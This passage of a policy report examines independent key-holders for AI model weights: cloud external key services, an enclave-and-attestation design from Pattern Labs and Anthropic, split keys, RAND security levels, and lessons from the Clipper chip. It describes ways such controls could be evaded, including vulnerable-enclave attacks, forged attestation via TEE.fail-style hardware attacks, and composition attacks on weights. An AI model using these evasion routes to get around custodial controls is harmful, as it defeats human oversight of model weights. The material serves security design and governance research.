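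The service continues as Germany Data Boundary by T-Systems, and Google Cloud's document of the same name lists its restrictions. Customers can create only externally held keys and must keep their data in Google's Frankfurt region. They can't suspend a virtual server, because Google would save its memory to a disk that their keys can't protect. They also can't use the fast disks attached directly to a server, which their keys can't protect either. Both restrictions could affect a model developer, since a suspended server might have readable weights in memory and fast local disks help when loading a file of several terabytes. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, is not in the table of supported products, although customers can still run models on rented servers.

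The restrictions also have exceptions. The access controls do not cover small pieces of customer data that Google's Bigtable database uses to divide up tables, and Google's staff can see them. Customers can loosen some settings themselves, which matters more for a developer's key-holder. If an administrator removes a storage service from the list of those that must use the customer's keys, Google encrypts new data there with its own keys. Existing files would still need the outside key, but a developer with readable weights could save a second copy that did not. T-Systems' customers have no motive to bypass their own protection, but a developer might, so a key-holder for weights would have to control those settings as well as the key.

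By late 2025, Google Cloud (2025) was working with regional partners in several other European countries, including Spain, Italy and Belgium. The French partner is S3NS, a joint venture that Thales and Google launched in 2022 and Thales controls. Its cloud is built on Google's technology and in December 2025 received SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's strictest qualification for cloud services. Bada (2026) reported in *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »* that S3NS had more than 130 customers, including the electricity company EDF, and that its services cost about 15–20% more than the same ones on Google's public cloud. This premium covers the whole service, so the share due to key-holding is unknown.

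Thales is setting up a similar system in Germany. Chizhik (2026), in *Google hands over Sovereign Cloud to Thales*, described a legally separate German company, under Thales rather than Google, that was due to run the platform and hold its keys by the end of 2026. Bada reported that the system was in three data centres near Berlin by November, with security certifications expected in early 2027.

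Thales thus operates the platform as well as keeping keys, a larger role than T-Systems has in Google's German region. A key-holder for weights in that position could see far more of what the developer was doing and could shut down servers that were already running a model. It would also hold both the encrypted files and the key, which would make it a better target for thieves and give it more power to misuse. Thales still depends on Google for software. Thales says it could keep its systems running for up to twelve months if Google cut off updates. S3NS is working with Google to identify replacements for the components it relies on.

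### Amazon's and Microsoft's versions

Amazon calls its version an external key store. T-Systems runs one for Amazon's customers too, using Thales key management software. In the earlier version of its Google service, customers had to ask T-Systems to create or replace a key. In the Amazon service, described in T-Systems' *External Key Management for AWS* (2022), T-Systems maintains the infrastructure, and customers create, change and delete keys themselves through a website. T-Systems keeps the key secure but leaves decisions about its use to the customer.

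Microsoft's Double Key Encryption protects individual documents and emails with two keys, one held by Microsoft and the other by the customer, and opening a file requires both. Microsoft's servers can't read the protected text, so features that search or scan it don't work. The problem is worse for an AI model, because a server can't run the model at all without readable weights.

The second product is closer to Google's. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes how a customer or a trusted third party can keep a key in its own hardware and disconnect that hardware to stop all further use of the key. Customers have to apply for access to the preview, and the external key supports fewer operations than Microsoft's own key service. Securosys, which makes hardware security modules, gives a limit of 250 milliseconds for answering each request.

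Microsoft discourages customers from using an outside key unless regulations or contracts require one, arguing that its standard service is more reliable and at least as secure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in keeping keys on its own systems, but its point about reliability is sound. Its service guarantee doesn't apply after a request leaves Microsoft's systems for the outside one, so the key-holder is responsible for any outage beyond that point. For model weights, an outside key would be meant to give someone other than the developer a say in decryption, which a more reliable service under the developer's control would not do.

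Eviden (2026), a French supplier, now lets customers of Microsoft's cloud run its key service on a confidential virtual machine inside Microsoft's data centre, while keeping the hardware module that protects the master keys outside. Requests travel a shorter distance because the key service is close to the data. But the software that answers them runs on Microsoft's machines, so the key-holder has to trust those machines' hardware to keep Microsoft out.

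## Releasing keys for model weights: the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

With the cloud services described so far, a key-holder can choose which account receives a data key but has little evidence of what software will use it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design that provides much of this evidence. Its key service releases the key to a model's weights only to an enclave that has proved what code it is running. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company.

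The white paper sets out design principles and does not report on a working system. It covers only inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The design's main purpose is to let a developer run a model on another company's machines without that company seeing the weights. An independent key-holder would use the same mechanism to restrain the developer, so the design would also have to guard against the developer.

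### Enclaves and attestation

Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. A server therefore needs decrypted weights to run a model, and an enclave is meant to hide those weights from everyone, including the server's operator.

On an ordinary server, the operating system and any administrator who controls it can read every program's memory. The hardware stops the operating system from reading the memory of an enclave, which can be a single program or a whole virtual machine. It also disables the debugging tools that programmers use to look inside running software. In the white paper's design, the enclave can communicate only through one fixed channel to ordinary software on the same server.

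Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the machine computes hashes of the enclave's program, its operating system and the start-up process. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. The machine puts these hashes, called measurements, into an attestation document and signs it with a private key that nobody should be able to extract. A key service can check the signature and compare the measurements with those of an approved program. If a developer added one line of code that copied the weights to a disk, the measurements would no longer match and the key service would refuse to release the key for the weights.

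A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so somebody has to read the code first. The signature is also only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing hardware. That could be the developer itself if, like Google, it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

AI models run mostly on accelerators, specialised chips that are separate from a server's main processor, so the protected area has to include them too. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features and can receive encrypted weights. An ordinary accelerator can instead be attached to the main processor's enclave, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is "not airtight". Large models also run on many accelerators at once, and the white paper does not cover the security of the connections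 between them.

### How the data key reaches the enclave

The design uses envelope encryption. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage with the wrapped data key beside them. When a server needs to run the model, the process is as follows:

1. Ordinary software on the server starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half to itself.
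3. The machine produces a signed attestation document that contains the enclave's measurements and the public half of the temporary pair.
4. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends it the document and the wrapped data key.
5. The key service checks the signature and the measurements. If they satisfy its policy, it unwraps the data key.
6. The key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends back the result.
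7. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and begins answering requests.

Writing D for the data key and E for the temporary public key, the two messages that matter are:

attestation document = Sign(hardware key, measurements and E)

reply = Encrypt(E, D)

The temporary key is necessary because every message passes through software on the server, which an attacker may control. The attacker can intercept the reply but cannot read it without the private key inside the enclave. The attacker also cannot put a different public key into the document, because the hardware's signature covers E as well as the measurements.

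Amazon's ordinary Decrypt command returns the unencrypted data key to any server with permission. In this design, only the enclave receives the data key, and a key-holder can refuse to approve any program that would save the key or send it elsewhere.

The key service has to validate signatures correctly, or an attacker could replace the enclave's program with a malicious one and still receive the key. It must also refuse requests from any enclave running in debug mode, because that mode lets the operator look inside the enclave.

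### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places where a developer could run the key service.

| Location | Who might get around it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the cloud provider that runs the model | An intruder in that account, or the provider | Easy to set up, but the developer has to trust the provider |
| A machine the developer owns | An intruder on that machine | The developer has to build a secure key service, check attestation correctly and protect a connection over an outside network |
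| Inside the enclave that runs the model | Someone who breaks into the enclave or tampers with its code | The enclave may have nowhere to store a key permanently |

Anthropic and Pattern Labs illustrate the weakness of a cloud account with the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, and edits that key's policy to gain permission to decrypt. The edited policy no longer requires an enclave, so the attacker can decrypt the weights without touching the enclave, however well it works.

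In all three locations, the developer could get around a key-holder, because it controls the cloud account, owns the separate machine and would normally write the code for a key service inside the enclave. An independent key-holder would therefore run the key service on its own machines. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if anyone except the model's owner hosts the key service, and only a software policy protects the key, a host that obtains the encrypted files can decrypt the weights. A developer would have good reason to reject a key-holder that could do this, but dividing the key between the developer and the key-holder removes the problem.

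The white paper also suggests keeping the key service offline for especially risky models under strict access control. Staff or software would connect it only when an enclave needed to decrypt the weights. An attacker can't send requests to a disconnected machine, and someone at the key-holder could consider each request before connecting the service. This would suit a model that a developer had withheld from release and ran a few times a month for testing, but not a model with customers, because its servers may need to restart at any time.

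### How developers approve access to weights

Some developers already require two people to agree before anyone can work directly with weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the system the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves their identity, and give a justification. A second person must approve the request when it is made, and the permission expires automatically.

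This is one of more than 100 security controls Anthropic announced for the model. It means a thief who takes over one employee's account will probably not reach the weights. Anthropic describes the second approval as peer review and does not mention an approver from outside the company. The scope Anthropic sets for these protections also excludes "sophisticated insiders," a category that includes employees who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. Two such employees could approve each other's requests, and a senior manager could tell both of them to do so.

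RAND has proposed stricter internal rules as part of a scale of five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

- SL3 should stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5 should plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states.

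At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights, and no more than 20 people may have the power to make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, so that other staff have time to block it. The developer applies these rules to its own staff.

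*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, the highest level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft requires two people to authorize operations that the developer designates as sensitive, particularly those involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone in the highest of five staff vetting tiers. The developer can enforce the rule by dividing a key between people or by using approval software. The draft also includes NIST's advice to rotate the duty among staff, which makes collusion harder. It does not require either approver to come from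 outside the company.

Other parts of the draft would make an outside approver difficult to add. The network that holds protected models cannot have external connections, so a key-holder could not answer requests over the internet and would need equipment and staff at a site that met the developer's physical security rules. Under the draft's vetting system, the developer would also decide whether those staff could enter without an escort. A key-holder would be less independent if the developer could exclude its employees from the building. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether governments should help with vetting, which would make the key-holder less dependent on the developer but more dependent on a government.

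### Dividing the key with an outside party

The white paper's design could be adapted so that decrypting the weights requires the consent of both the developer and an independent key-holder. The illustrative version below is not part of the published design. It splits the data key D into two random-looking shares, S₁ and S₂, so that D = S₁ ⊕ S₂, where ⊕ is the bit-by-bit comparison from the earlier example with 1011 and 0110.

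To prepare a model:

1. An enclave running code that both parties have approved generates D and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The enclave generates a random 256-bit string, S₁, and calculates S₂ = D ⊕ S₁.
3. It sends S₁ to the developer's key service and S₂ to the key-holder's, encrypting each share so that only its recipient can read it. It then erases D.

To run the model:

1. The enclave on the server sends its attestation document to both key services.
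2. Each service checks the document against its own policy. If satisfied, it encrypts its share with the enclave's temporary public key and sends the result.
3. The enclave decrypts both shares, calculates S₁ ⊕ S₂ to recover D, and decrypts the weights.

Either party can block decryption by withholding its share. An attacker who took over the developer's cloud account would get S₁, which is useless on its own. The key-holder never learns D.

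Splitting the data key into two shares also improves on encrypting it in two layers, because only the approved enclave has the whole key. With two layers, the developer removes the inner layer last and ends up with the plain data key. Both parties would need secure backups of their shares.

If a developer ran 1,000 enclaves and each restarted once a week, the key-holder would receive about 143 requests a day. If a person spent 15 minutes on each, reviewing them would take 250 hours a week, which is more than six full-time jobs. Almost all the requests would look the same, so the reviewers would probably stop reading them carefully. Requests would also arrive in bursts. A power failure could force several hundred enclaves to restart within an hour, while customers waited.

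Routine restarts would therefore need an automatic policy, and people would decide only when to change it. The figures in this table are assumptions for the same developer.

| Event | Times a year | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An enclave restarts with approved code, an approved model and an approved site | 52,000 | Automatic policy |
| The developer wants to run new code | 26 | People |
| The developer wants to run a new model | 6 | People |
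| The developer wants to use a new site | 4 | People |

The key-holder's staff would make 36 decisions a year, or three a month, and could spend several days on most of them. They could also set limits on the automatic policy, such as an alert if requests came from 3,000 different machines when the developer had said it was using 1,000.

Automatic approval also reduces the damage from an outage. If the key-holder's service failed for a day, about 143 enclaves could not restart, but the rest would keep running. Because a running enclave is unaffected until it restarts, a refusal could also take up to a week to take effect on every enclave.

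### Who approves the code

With Google's reason codes, a key-holder relies on another company's statement about why it wants the data, whereas attestation gives the key-holder evidence of which program will receive the key. Whoever chooses the programs on the approved list decides what can be done with the weights. If the only approved program accepts text and returns text, the developer can serve customers but can't retrain the model or copy it. But if the developer chooses the programs, it can approve one that writes the weights to disk, and the key-holder's service will release the key to that program.

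To approve a program, the key-holder has to read its source code and check that the compiled program matches. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if any one party controls the compilation, the others can't be sure what has been added. Their preferred remedies include a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. The key-holder could then compile the program itself and compare the result with the developer's. If the build isn't reproducible, the key-holder could use tools that analyse the compiled program, or rely on a program that an outside organisation has built and checked.

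The enclave runs third-party software as well as the code written for it. This software includes programming-language tools and libraries for running AI models, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights. The white paper recommends including as little of it as possible, but a key-holder would still need engineers who understood what remained. Many such engineers work for AI developers or cloud providers, so the key-holder might struggle to hire staff with no ties to the companies it was supposed to check.

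The program may not need to change often, because in the white paper's design it is a general-purpose loader that can run many different models and contains no secrets of its own. The measurements therefore do not show which model the enclave will run. The key-holder would control that by holding a different share for each model.

If engineers find a flaw in an approved program, someone has to remove that program from the key service's policy. Otherwise an attacker can start the old program, pass attestation legitimately and use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. A developer trying to evade its key-holder could do the same, and would know the flaws in its own code best. But if the key-holder withdrew approval for the program in use, no enclave could restart until the key-holder approved a repaired version. The key-holder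 would need reviewers on call who could approve one within hours.

Research on a model is harder to supervise than inference. RAND observes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives users full access to the weights. Restricting what each program can do may not be enough, because someone can repeatedly run a function that returns one weight at a time until they have all of them. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which individually authorised operations together leak the data. Their draft bans interactive coding on systems with direct access to protected weights, and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there.

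Another approach is to limit how much data can leave. RAND suggests that researchers could run any code on a secure server whose output was limited to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying the 4-terabyte model from the earlier example would take more than 1,100 years at that rate. Even if a thief kept only 4 bits of each weight, which can be enough for decent performance, copying would take about 285 years. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such limits would work without obstructing legitimate use. The limits would restrain the developer only if someone else controlled the equipment that enforced them.

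A key-holder who approves the code still does not know why someone is using the model. The same inference program could help a customer find flaws in its own software or help the developer find flaws in a competitor's, and the measurements would be identical in both cases. The key-holder could insist on a program that blocked certain requests, kept a record of them or stopped after a fixed number, but it would then be regulating how the developer used the model, which requires much more judgement than guarding a key.

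### Readable copies from before encryption

Developers normally train a model outside an enclave, so they already have readable copies of the weights by the time an enclave encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The developer can secure its training servers as well as possible and destroy the readable weights once it has an encrypted copy, or it can train the model inside an enclave and encrypt the weights before they leave. The white paper mentions that, for the most dangerous models, a developer may want to keep the weights inaccessible even to itself from the start of training, but it leaves the design of such a system to others.

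Destroying the readable copies makes sense for a developer worried about thieves, because the developer wants those copies gone. It is much less useful to a key-holder, who can watch the developer erase copies without knowing whether any remain. RAND's warning that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security also applies here.

An earlier version of the model could be almost as useful as the finished one. If training takes 100 days and the developer keeps a readable copy from day 95, it would have to repeat only five days of training to produce a model much like the one the key-holder is guarding. The enclave would therefore have to cover most of the training process, not just the last stage, including any earlier model that the developer used as a starting point.

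Training in an enclave is harder than inference because the accelerators constantly exchange data, and every connection between them needs encryption. In 2024 RAND considered enclaves on accelerators too immature for production use, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed that they were important. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still listed as an open question whether chips that met their requirements would be available in time.

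Engineers also change the code during training to fix faults and try improvements. Each change would alter the measurements, so the key-holder would have to approve the new program before it could load saved weights. A key-holder could approve a range of settings in advance, but new code would still need review. If the review took two days, a large and expensive group of chips might sit idle.

A key-holder could not reliably restrict how a developer uses models the developer has already trained, because the developer has had access to the unencrypted weights. The arrangement would have to start with a future model, and the developer would have to agree to it before training began.

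### Keeping the key inside the enclave

RAND sets three conditions for using enclaves at SL4. The enclave must resist physical attacks. It must run only audited and signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stored only there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the last condition as effectively requiring a key service inside the enclave for SL4 and SL5.

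Storing a key-holder's share outside the enclave conflicts with RAND's rule. The rule makes sense as a defense against theft, since nobody can steal a key from an outside key service that never held it. But an enclave that already has the whole key can use it without anybody's consent.

The rule is also awkward in practice because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, some enclaves have no permanent storage. A developer could keep the key in the encrypted memory of an enclave that runs all the time, but a power failure would erase the key unless another enclave had a copy.

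One compromise would be to store the whole key in the enclave and approve only code that waits for the key-holder's signed permission before decrypting the weights. This would satisfy RAND's wording, but anyone who broke into the enclave could take the key and use it without permission. If the key were split into two shares, an intruder who broke in before the key-holder had sent S₂ would not find a usable key.

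Alternatively, the developer and the key-holder could each keep their share in their own enclave. The whole key would then exist only in the enclaves that prepared or ran the model. This doesn't strictly follow RAND's rule, but it preserves much of the rule's protection against theft and makes the key-holder's consent harder to bypass. It would probably be the better choice for a system meant to restrain the developer.

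RAND's measures for SL5 also include an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out alternative access and systems for retrieving keys. Keeping spare shares for when a key-holder is unavailable would be hard to reconcile with this policy.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

Attestation depends on hardware in the developer's or its cloud provider's own building. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that involve attaching a device to a server's memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that TEE.fail is cheap and fairly simple, and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

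In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD took the same view, according to SecurityWeek. SecurityWeek also quoted the researchers as saying that their attack breaks attestation for Nvidia's accelerators. Nvidia's system relies on the enclave in the main processor, so a failure there affects both.

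The manufacturers' position is reasonable for many cloud customers, whose provider guards its data centres and would lose business if it attacked their servers. But the party that a key-holder for AI weights is meant to restrain may own the servers, employ the guards and control the operating system. If the developer could forge an attestation document, it could pass off an unprotected machine as an approved enclave. Both key services would then release their shares, giving the developer the data key, and the key-holder's log would show an ordinary restart.

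Better hardware may eventually make this harder. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to detect tampering wherever they handle unencrypted data, and suggest that the accelerators could then erase the data. But according to the draft, commercial manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, and new security features take years to develop. Developers would have to ask for these features while the chips were still being designed.

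Until such chips are available, a key-holder would have to control access to the machines as well as the key. It could register each approved machine, inspect it before use and refuse requests from all other machines. The SL5 draft already requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone works unescorted in the most secure areas, and one of them could work for the key-holder. With 1,000 enclaves spread over several sites, this would require inspectors and guards at every site around the clock.

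## The Clipper chip: encryption keys held by two US government agencies

Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design and the cloud services leave open who would act as an independent key-holder. The US government faced a similar choice in the 1990s with the Clipper chip, the best-known attempt by a government to place encryption keys with designated third parties. The chip encrypted telephone calls, and two government agencies held parts of its key so that investigators could listen to calls they had legal authority to tap. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned the idea in 2000. Critics of the chip made arguments that anyone proposing a key-holder for model weights would have to answer.

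### How investigators would decrypt a call

In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting ordinary telephone calls. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it in return for the government's promise to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

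The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, used a form of envelope encryption. Each call had a new session key, which did the job of a data key. Each chip also had a permanent 80-bit key of its own, the unit key, which wrapped the session key. The chip sent the wrapped session key along with the call, together with its own serial number. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an American scientific advisory body, describes what investigators would do next:

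1. They record the encrypted call and use a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number.
2. They send the serial number to two escrow agents, the organisations that store the parts of each unit key.
3. Each agent releases its part, and the investigators combine the two parts to get the unit key.
4. They unwrap the session key and decrypt the call.

The two parts worked like the shares in the earlier example with 1011 and 0110, so neither agent could learn anything about the key from its own part.

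The arrangement was weaker once investigators had the whole key. *It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) points out that they could then decrypt every later call on that telephone, including the other person's side. The owner could not change the key, which lasted as long as the chip. Investigators were supposed to lose the ability to decrypt when the wiretap ended, but with the first version of their equipment somebody had to delete the key by hand. The agencies, like a cloud key service, could not take back a key they had released.

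### Two agents under one government

The White House left the choice of key-holders to the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI, so the head of federal law enforcement chose the organisations that would answer law enforcement's requests. In February 1994 she named the Commerce Department's NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) attributes the choice to their ability to protect sensitive information and respond quickly to wiretap requests.

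Harris (1994), testifying to Congress for the Justice Department, called the agents "two independent entities". They belonged to separate departments, so one corrupt employee or one burglary would not expose a key. But both were in the executive branch and answered to the same President as the FBI, so dividing the key did little to protect callers against a decision by the government itself.

The agents also had almost no discretion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994) required legal authority for every wiretap, such as a court order. Federal investigators then sent each agent a certificate that identified the investigating agency, the source of its authority, the authority's expiry date and the chip's serial number. On receiving it, each agent "shall release" its part of the key. If the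 certificate came from an investigative agency, a government lawyer had to confirm it, but could do so afterwards.

An agent could not refuse a properly completed request, even if it thought the wiretap unjustified, and the rules did not require it to check the certificate against the court order. As with Google's reason codes, the organisation that wanted access wrote its own justification. Having a second agent under the same obligation made theft harder and created another record of each request, but did not add a second judgement about whether to grant the request.

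People whose keys the escrow agents wrongly released had little legal recourse. The Justice Department's procedures gave them no rights, and a breach was not grounds for excluding lawfully acquired wiretap evidence from a trial. A victim of an illegal wiretap could sue the people who carried it out, but apparently not the escrow agents, even for negligence. A 1994 bill in Congress would have allowed claims against the government only for wilful unauthorised disclosures. Froomkin noted that the procedures did not rest on specific legislation, so the government could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public.

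In ordinary business, an escrow agent is a disinterested third party that must follow agreed rules and is liable for its mistakes. Froomkin called "escrow" a misnomer for Clipper because the arrangement served law enforcement rather than the people making the calls. A key-holder for model weights would need more of an ordinary escrow agent's independence, including rules that neither the developer nor any one official could rewrite alone.

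It would also need carefully designed liability rules. A developer that lost money because of a wrongful refusal would have an obvious claim for damages, but members of the public harmed by a wrongful approval might find it much harder to show that the key-holder was responsible. If only the developer could realistically sue, the key-holder would have a financial reason to approve doubtful requests.

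### Low sales and a flaw in the design

Clipper was voluntary, even for federal agencies, and Americans could legally use encryption to which the government had no key. Criminals who knew about the chip and companies worried about government surveillance therefore had good reason to choose something else. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy equipment that the US government had openly said it could decrypt.

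AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. It had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encryption devices by early 1996, but only two of the four versions contained Clipper. The version that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to US government customers. The Justice Department had announced an order for 9,000 Clipper telephones, so the government probably accounted for much of the demand. Price was another obstacle. Blaze observed that Clipper required a special chip, while software could increasingly encrypt communications at almost no extra cost.

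According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, an online guide to the controversy, documents released in 1995 showed that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that Clipper could succeed only if the government outlawed other encryption. A voluntary key-holder for model weights would face the same difficulty, since a developer that expects refusals can keep its own keys. Making the arrangement compulsory would be easier for weights than for telephones, because a law could name the few companies that train the most advanced models, while a ban on other encryption would have affected anyone with a telephone or computer.

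Blaze found a flaw in the design in 1994 while experimenting with a related device that the NSA had given him. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw let two people use Clipper's strong encryption while preventing investigators from decrypting their conversation, though it did not help outsiders listen to calls. NIST (1994) replied that the scheme still met its basic objective of combining secure communications with lawful wiretaps. That may have been true for most users, who would not have bothered to evade the scheme, but the people most willing to evade it would have included the criminals whom investigators wanted to hear.

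Blaze later wrote that Clipper would probably have failed even without the flaw. His finding is still relevant to model weights because Clipper's safeguards had to work on equipment in the user's possession. A developer would likewise own the machines running its models, and would have far more engineers than the average telephone customer to look for ways to bypass a key-holder. The NSA let Blaze examine its device and publish what he found. A key-holder would benefit from similar outside testing, preferably before the developer started using the system.

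### Stolen keys and dishonest staff

The government tried several successors to Clipper, often under the name "key recovery". Eleven specialists, including Blaze, argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) that any such system would give attackers a new way to reach private data. Keys collected in one place would be an attractive target, and employees might misuse them out of greed, ideology or fear of blackmail.

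All eleven returned to the subject, with four new co-authors, after leaders in the US and Britain again called for access to encrypted data. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) cited abuses of similar systems that had by then come to light. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used wiretapping features built into a telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over ten years.

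This objection is much weaker for a key-holder that has only one share of the key to a model. Clipper's agents together held everything needed to decrypt a recorded call without the caller's help, whereas the key-holder's share would be useless without the developer's share and the encrypted weights. A bribed employee of the key-holder could approve a request the key-holder should have refused, but the developer would then have only the access it would have had without a key-holder. Secret releases would also be less of a problem because decryption would need the developer's participation. These advantages depend on requiring the developer's share every time, which a simple 2 of 3 scheme does not do.

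Sabotage would remain a serious threat. The National Research Council warned that some people might see the destruction of an escrow agent's facility as "a blow for freedom and liberty". Opponents of a key-holder for AI might see an attack on its facility the same way, and a criminal could demand a ransom for the only copy of a key share. Backing up the shares would reduce the danger.

### Complexity, speed and cost

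In 1997 Abelson and colleagues expected a worldwide key-holding system to involve thousands of products, thousands of organisations holding keys, millions of users and hundreds of billions of session keys by 2000. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys. Each key-holder would have to confirm who was asking and whether they had authority, often within two hours. Abelson and colleagues warned that this would leave too little time to investigate a suspicious request.

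Very few organisations hold the weights of the most advanced models, so a key-holder could personally know its counterparts at each one. The same specialists thought such familiarity made it easier for a business to manage access to its own keys. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 enclaves, people had to make only 36 decisions a year and could spend days on most of them.

More time to respond to requests would also allow stronger security. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues noted that engineers would normally keep extremely valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but law enforcement's demand for rapid access made both impractical. A key-holder for weights could divide the key and keep offline the credentials needed to change its policy. The part of the system that handled routine restarts would still have to be online and respond quickly.

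Another technical objection to key recovery does not apply to model weights. Secure communication systems often delete each session key after use, so that a later theft cannot expose old conversations. Key recovery defeats the purpose of deleting keys, because somebody has to keep the ability to decrypt. A developer already needs to keep its stored weights decryptable for as long as it wants to use them.

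Complexity is a problem even in a system with few users. Abelson and colleagues described the NSA as perhaps the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world, yet outsiders found several failures in its escrow system. The design for model weights may have fewer participants, but it relies on enclaves, attestation, reproducible builds and large amounts of AI software. A mistake in any of these could let a developer run a model without the key-holder's real consent.

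Cost is a weaker objection for weights than for telephones. Abelson and colleagues estimated that dividing a key in half would at least double the cost of the agents, and that a global system could cost many billions of dollars. Most users would have paid for a feature that did nothing for them. A key-holder for weights that employed 30 people at $300,000 each, including overheads, would spend $9 million a year on staff, compared with the $78 million that training GPT-4 reportedly cost. Equipment and guards would add to this, but several developers could share the total cost.

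Funding is a harder problem, because a key-holder that relied on fees from the developers it supervised could lose much of its income after an unpopular refusal. Abelson and colleagues also warned that a key-holding company might, over the years, relax its security, go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor of its customers. The same could happen to a key-holder for weights, and because so few organisations would be involved, one takeover could change who controlled access to several leading models. The rules would need to restrict sales of the company and name a successor to receive its shares of the keys.

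### Competing jurisdictions

Abelson and colleagues suggested in 2015 that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data. They asked whether a British company would have to give Chinese police access if people in China used its messaging service. They also asked whether the US and Chinese governments could accept the same key-holder for messages between their countries, and whether both would have to agree before it released a key.

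Requiring both governments to agree would hinder an investigator who needed to read a message quickly. For model weights, requiring several parties to consent could be the purpose of the arrangement. If every key-holder had to agree, adding one in another country would make it harder for one government to obtain the weights. It would also give that country the power to stop a company from using its own model, which the company's home government might refuse to allow.

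A key-holder that moved abroad would still have to obey the law where it operated. The National Research Council made the same point about private escrow agents. Clipper's agents were supposed to release keys whenever investigators made a valid request, so an order to do so would not have conflicted with their role. But an order to release a share of a model's key could require the key-holder to approve a use it had refused. Governments have issued many orders to companies that hold data or keys since Clipper.

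## Government orders to key-holders and AI developers

A government can order a key-holder to hand over its key, to use it, or to refuse to use it. For model weights, an order to hand over the key is the most serious. If the developer and the key-holder each have a share of the key, a government that collects both shares and the encrypted files can read the weights on any machine, without an approved enclave. An order to use the key leaves the share with the key-holder, so each decryption still requires a request and creates a log entry. An order to refuse prevents new decryptions but doesn't affect servers that are already running the model.

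A key-holder can guard against an order to hand over its key share by keeping the share in a hardware module that never reveals it. It has no such defence against an order to approve or refuse a decryption request, because its job is to do either.

### Lavabit's email keys

Lavabit was an American email service with more than 400,000 users. On 28 June 2013 a court allowed the FBI to collect metadata about one user's emails, such as the sender, recipient and time, but not their content. In the federal appeal court's opinion, *In Re*, Judge Agee (2014) explained that Lavabit protected all its users' connections with five pairs of keys. A key that revealed one person's metadata could therefore expose everyone else's messages.

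Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted for almost six weeks:

- **28 June:** Levison told FBI agents that he did not intend to comply, although he led them to believe that he could decrypt the data.
- **13 July:** He offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day surveillance period, or occasionally as his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused, because it wanted the data in real time and could not check the accuracy of whatever he sent.
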